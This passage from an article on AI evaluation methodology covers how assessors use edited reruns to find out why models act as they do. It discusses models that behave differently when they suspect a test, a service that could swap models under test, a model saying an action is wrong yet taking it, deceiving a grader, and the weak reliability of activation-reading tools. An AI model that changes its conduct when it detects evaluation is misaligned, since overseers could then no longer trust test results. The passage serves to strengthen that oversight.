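A model that responds differently when its input looks like a test is usually not finkish in this strict sense, because its weights stay the same and whatever produces the disposition is still there. It is like a glass wrapped in packing material, which is still fragile but doesn't break because the wrapping protects it. A service that switched to a different model whenever its traffic looked like a test would be finkish.

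The difference affects what an assessor should check. To rule out a switch of models, the assessor needs proof that the tested weights are the deployed ones. That proof doesn't help if the agent suspects a test, in which case the assessor has to remove the signs of testing or measure how much they affect its behavior. Lewis's repair suggests a wording that covers both problems: "with the same weights, and without suspecting a test, the agent would not rent extra servers."

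### Finding causes in bulk, and reading activations

Incident investigators choose their edits by hand, but *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CHIVE that automates the process. CHIVE samples 30 responses from a model to each prompt, and a second model flags unexpected behaviors among them. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behavior recurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation. In one case, a model made a coding error because the names of two parameters had misled it, so renaming them should prevent the error.

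Thirty responses are enough to find large effects but can easily miss rare behavior. If a behavior occurs about half the time, the difference between two rates from 30 responses each has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. An action that occurs in 1% of responses has a 74% chance of never appearing in 30. Trying many edits also increases the risk of a false alarm. If 15 edits had no effect and each had an independent 5% chance of appearing to have one, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. An investigator can guard against this by retesting the most promising edit on fresh responses.

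Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Some predictors could use one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone, for either target model or any of the three families of predictor.

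The tools did pick up relevant information, since their output almost always described both the feature of the prompt and the behavior. But the output almost never linked the two as cause and effect, and both were usually already visible in the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviors they tested were simple and that the tools may do better on sophisticated ones, such as deceiving a grader, but they still advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

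In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one of Anthropic's tools gave a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic calls this evidence weak. Even if the signal is accurate, it doesn't show that the model would have acted differently without it. The edited reruns are better evidence on that question.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a position paper, sorts interpretability claims by the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder. Reading activations establishes associations. Changing activations and measuring the result supports claims about average effects over a set of prompts. Claims about what the model would have done on one prompt under a change that nobody made remain largely unverifiable, even when access to the model's internals gives an assessor more places to intervene.

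### Errors and their signs

| Error | How it shows in the data |
| --- | --- |
| Taking the actual outcome as the normal rate | Unedited reruns from the same point often end differently |
| Crediting an edit's content with the effect of editing | A neutral edit at the same place also changes the rate |
| Assuming that the model took in the edit | Neither its reasoning nor its answers to questions change |
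| Letting the edit reveal a test | The rate changes when only the signs of testing change |
| Mistaking inability for restraint | Runs end at obstacles, and the reasoning mentions obstacles more than harm |
| Taking a model's word for what it would do | It says an action is wrong and takes it in reruns from the same point |
| Ignoring what the transcript has already committed the model to | The same edit has less effect after a few more turns, or runs from the start give a different rate |
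| Changing two things at once | Undoing either change alone gives a different result |
| Drawing a strong conclusion from few runs | The confidence interval includes rates that would reverse the conclusion |
| Reporting the best of many edits | The effect shrinks or disappears in fresh reruns |
| Presenting a rate as a fact about one run | The report says "this run would have", but the data contain only rates |
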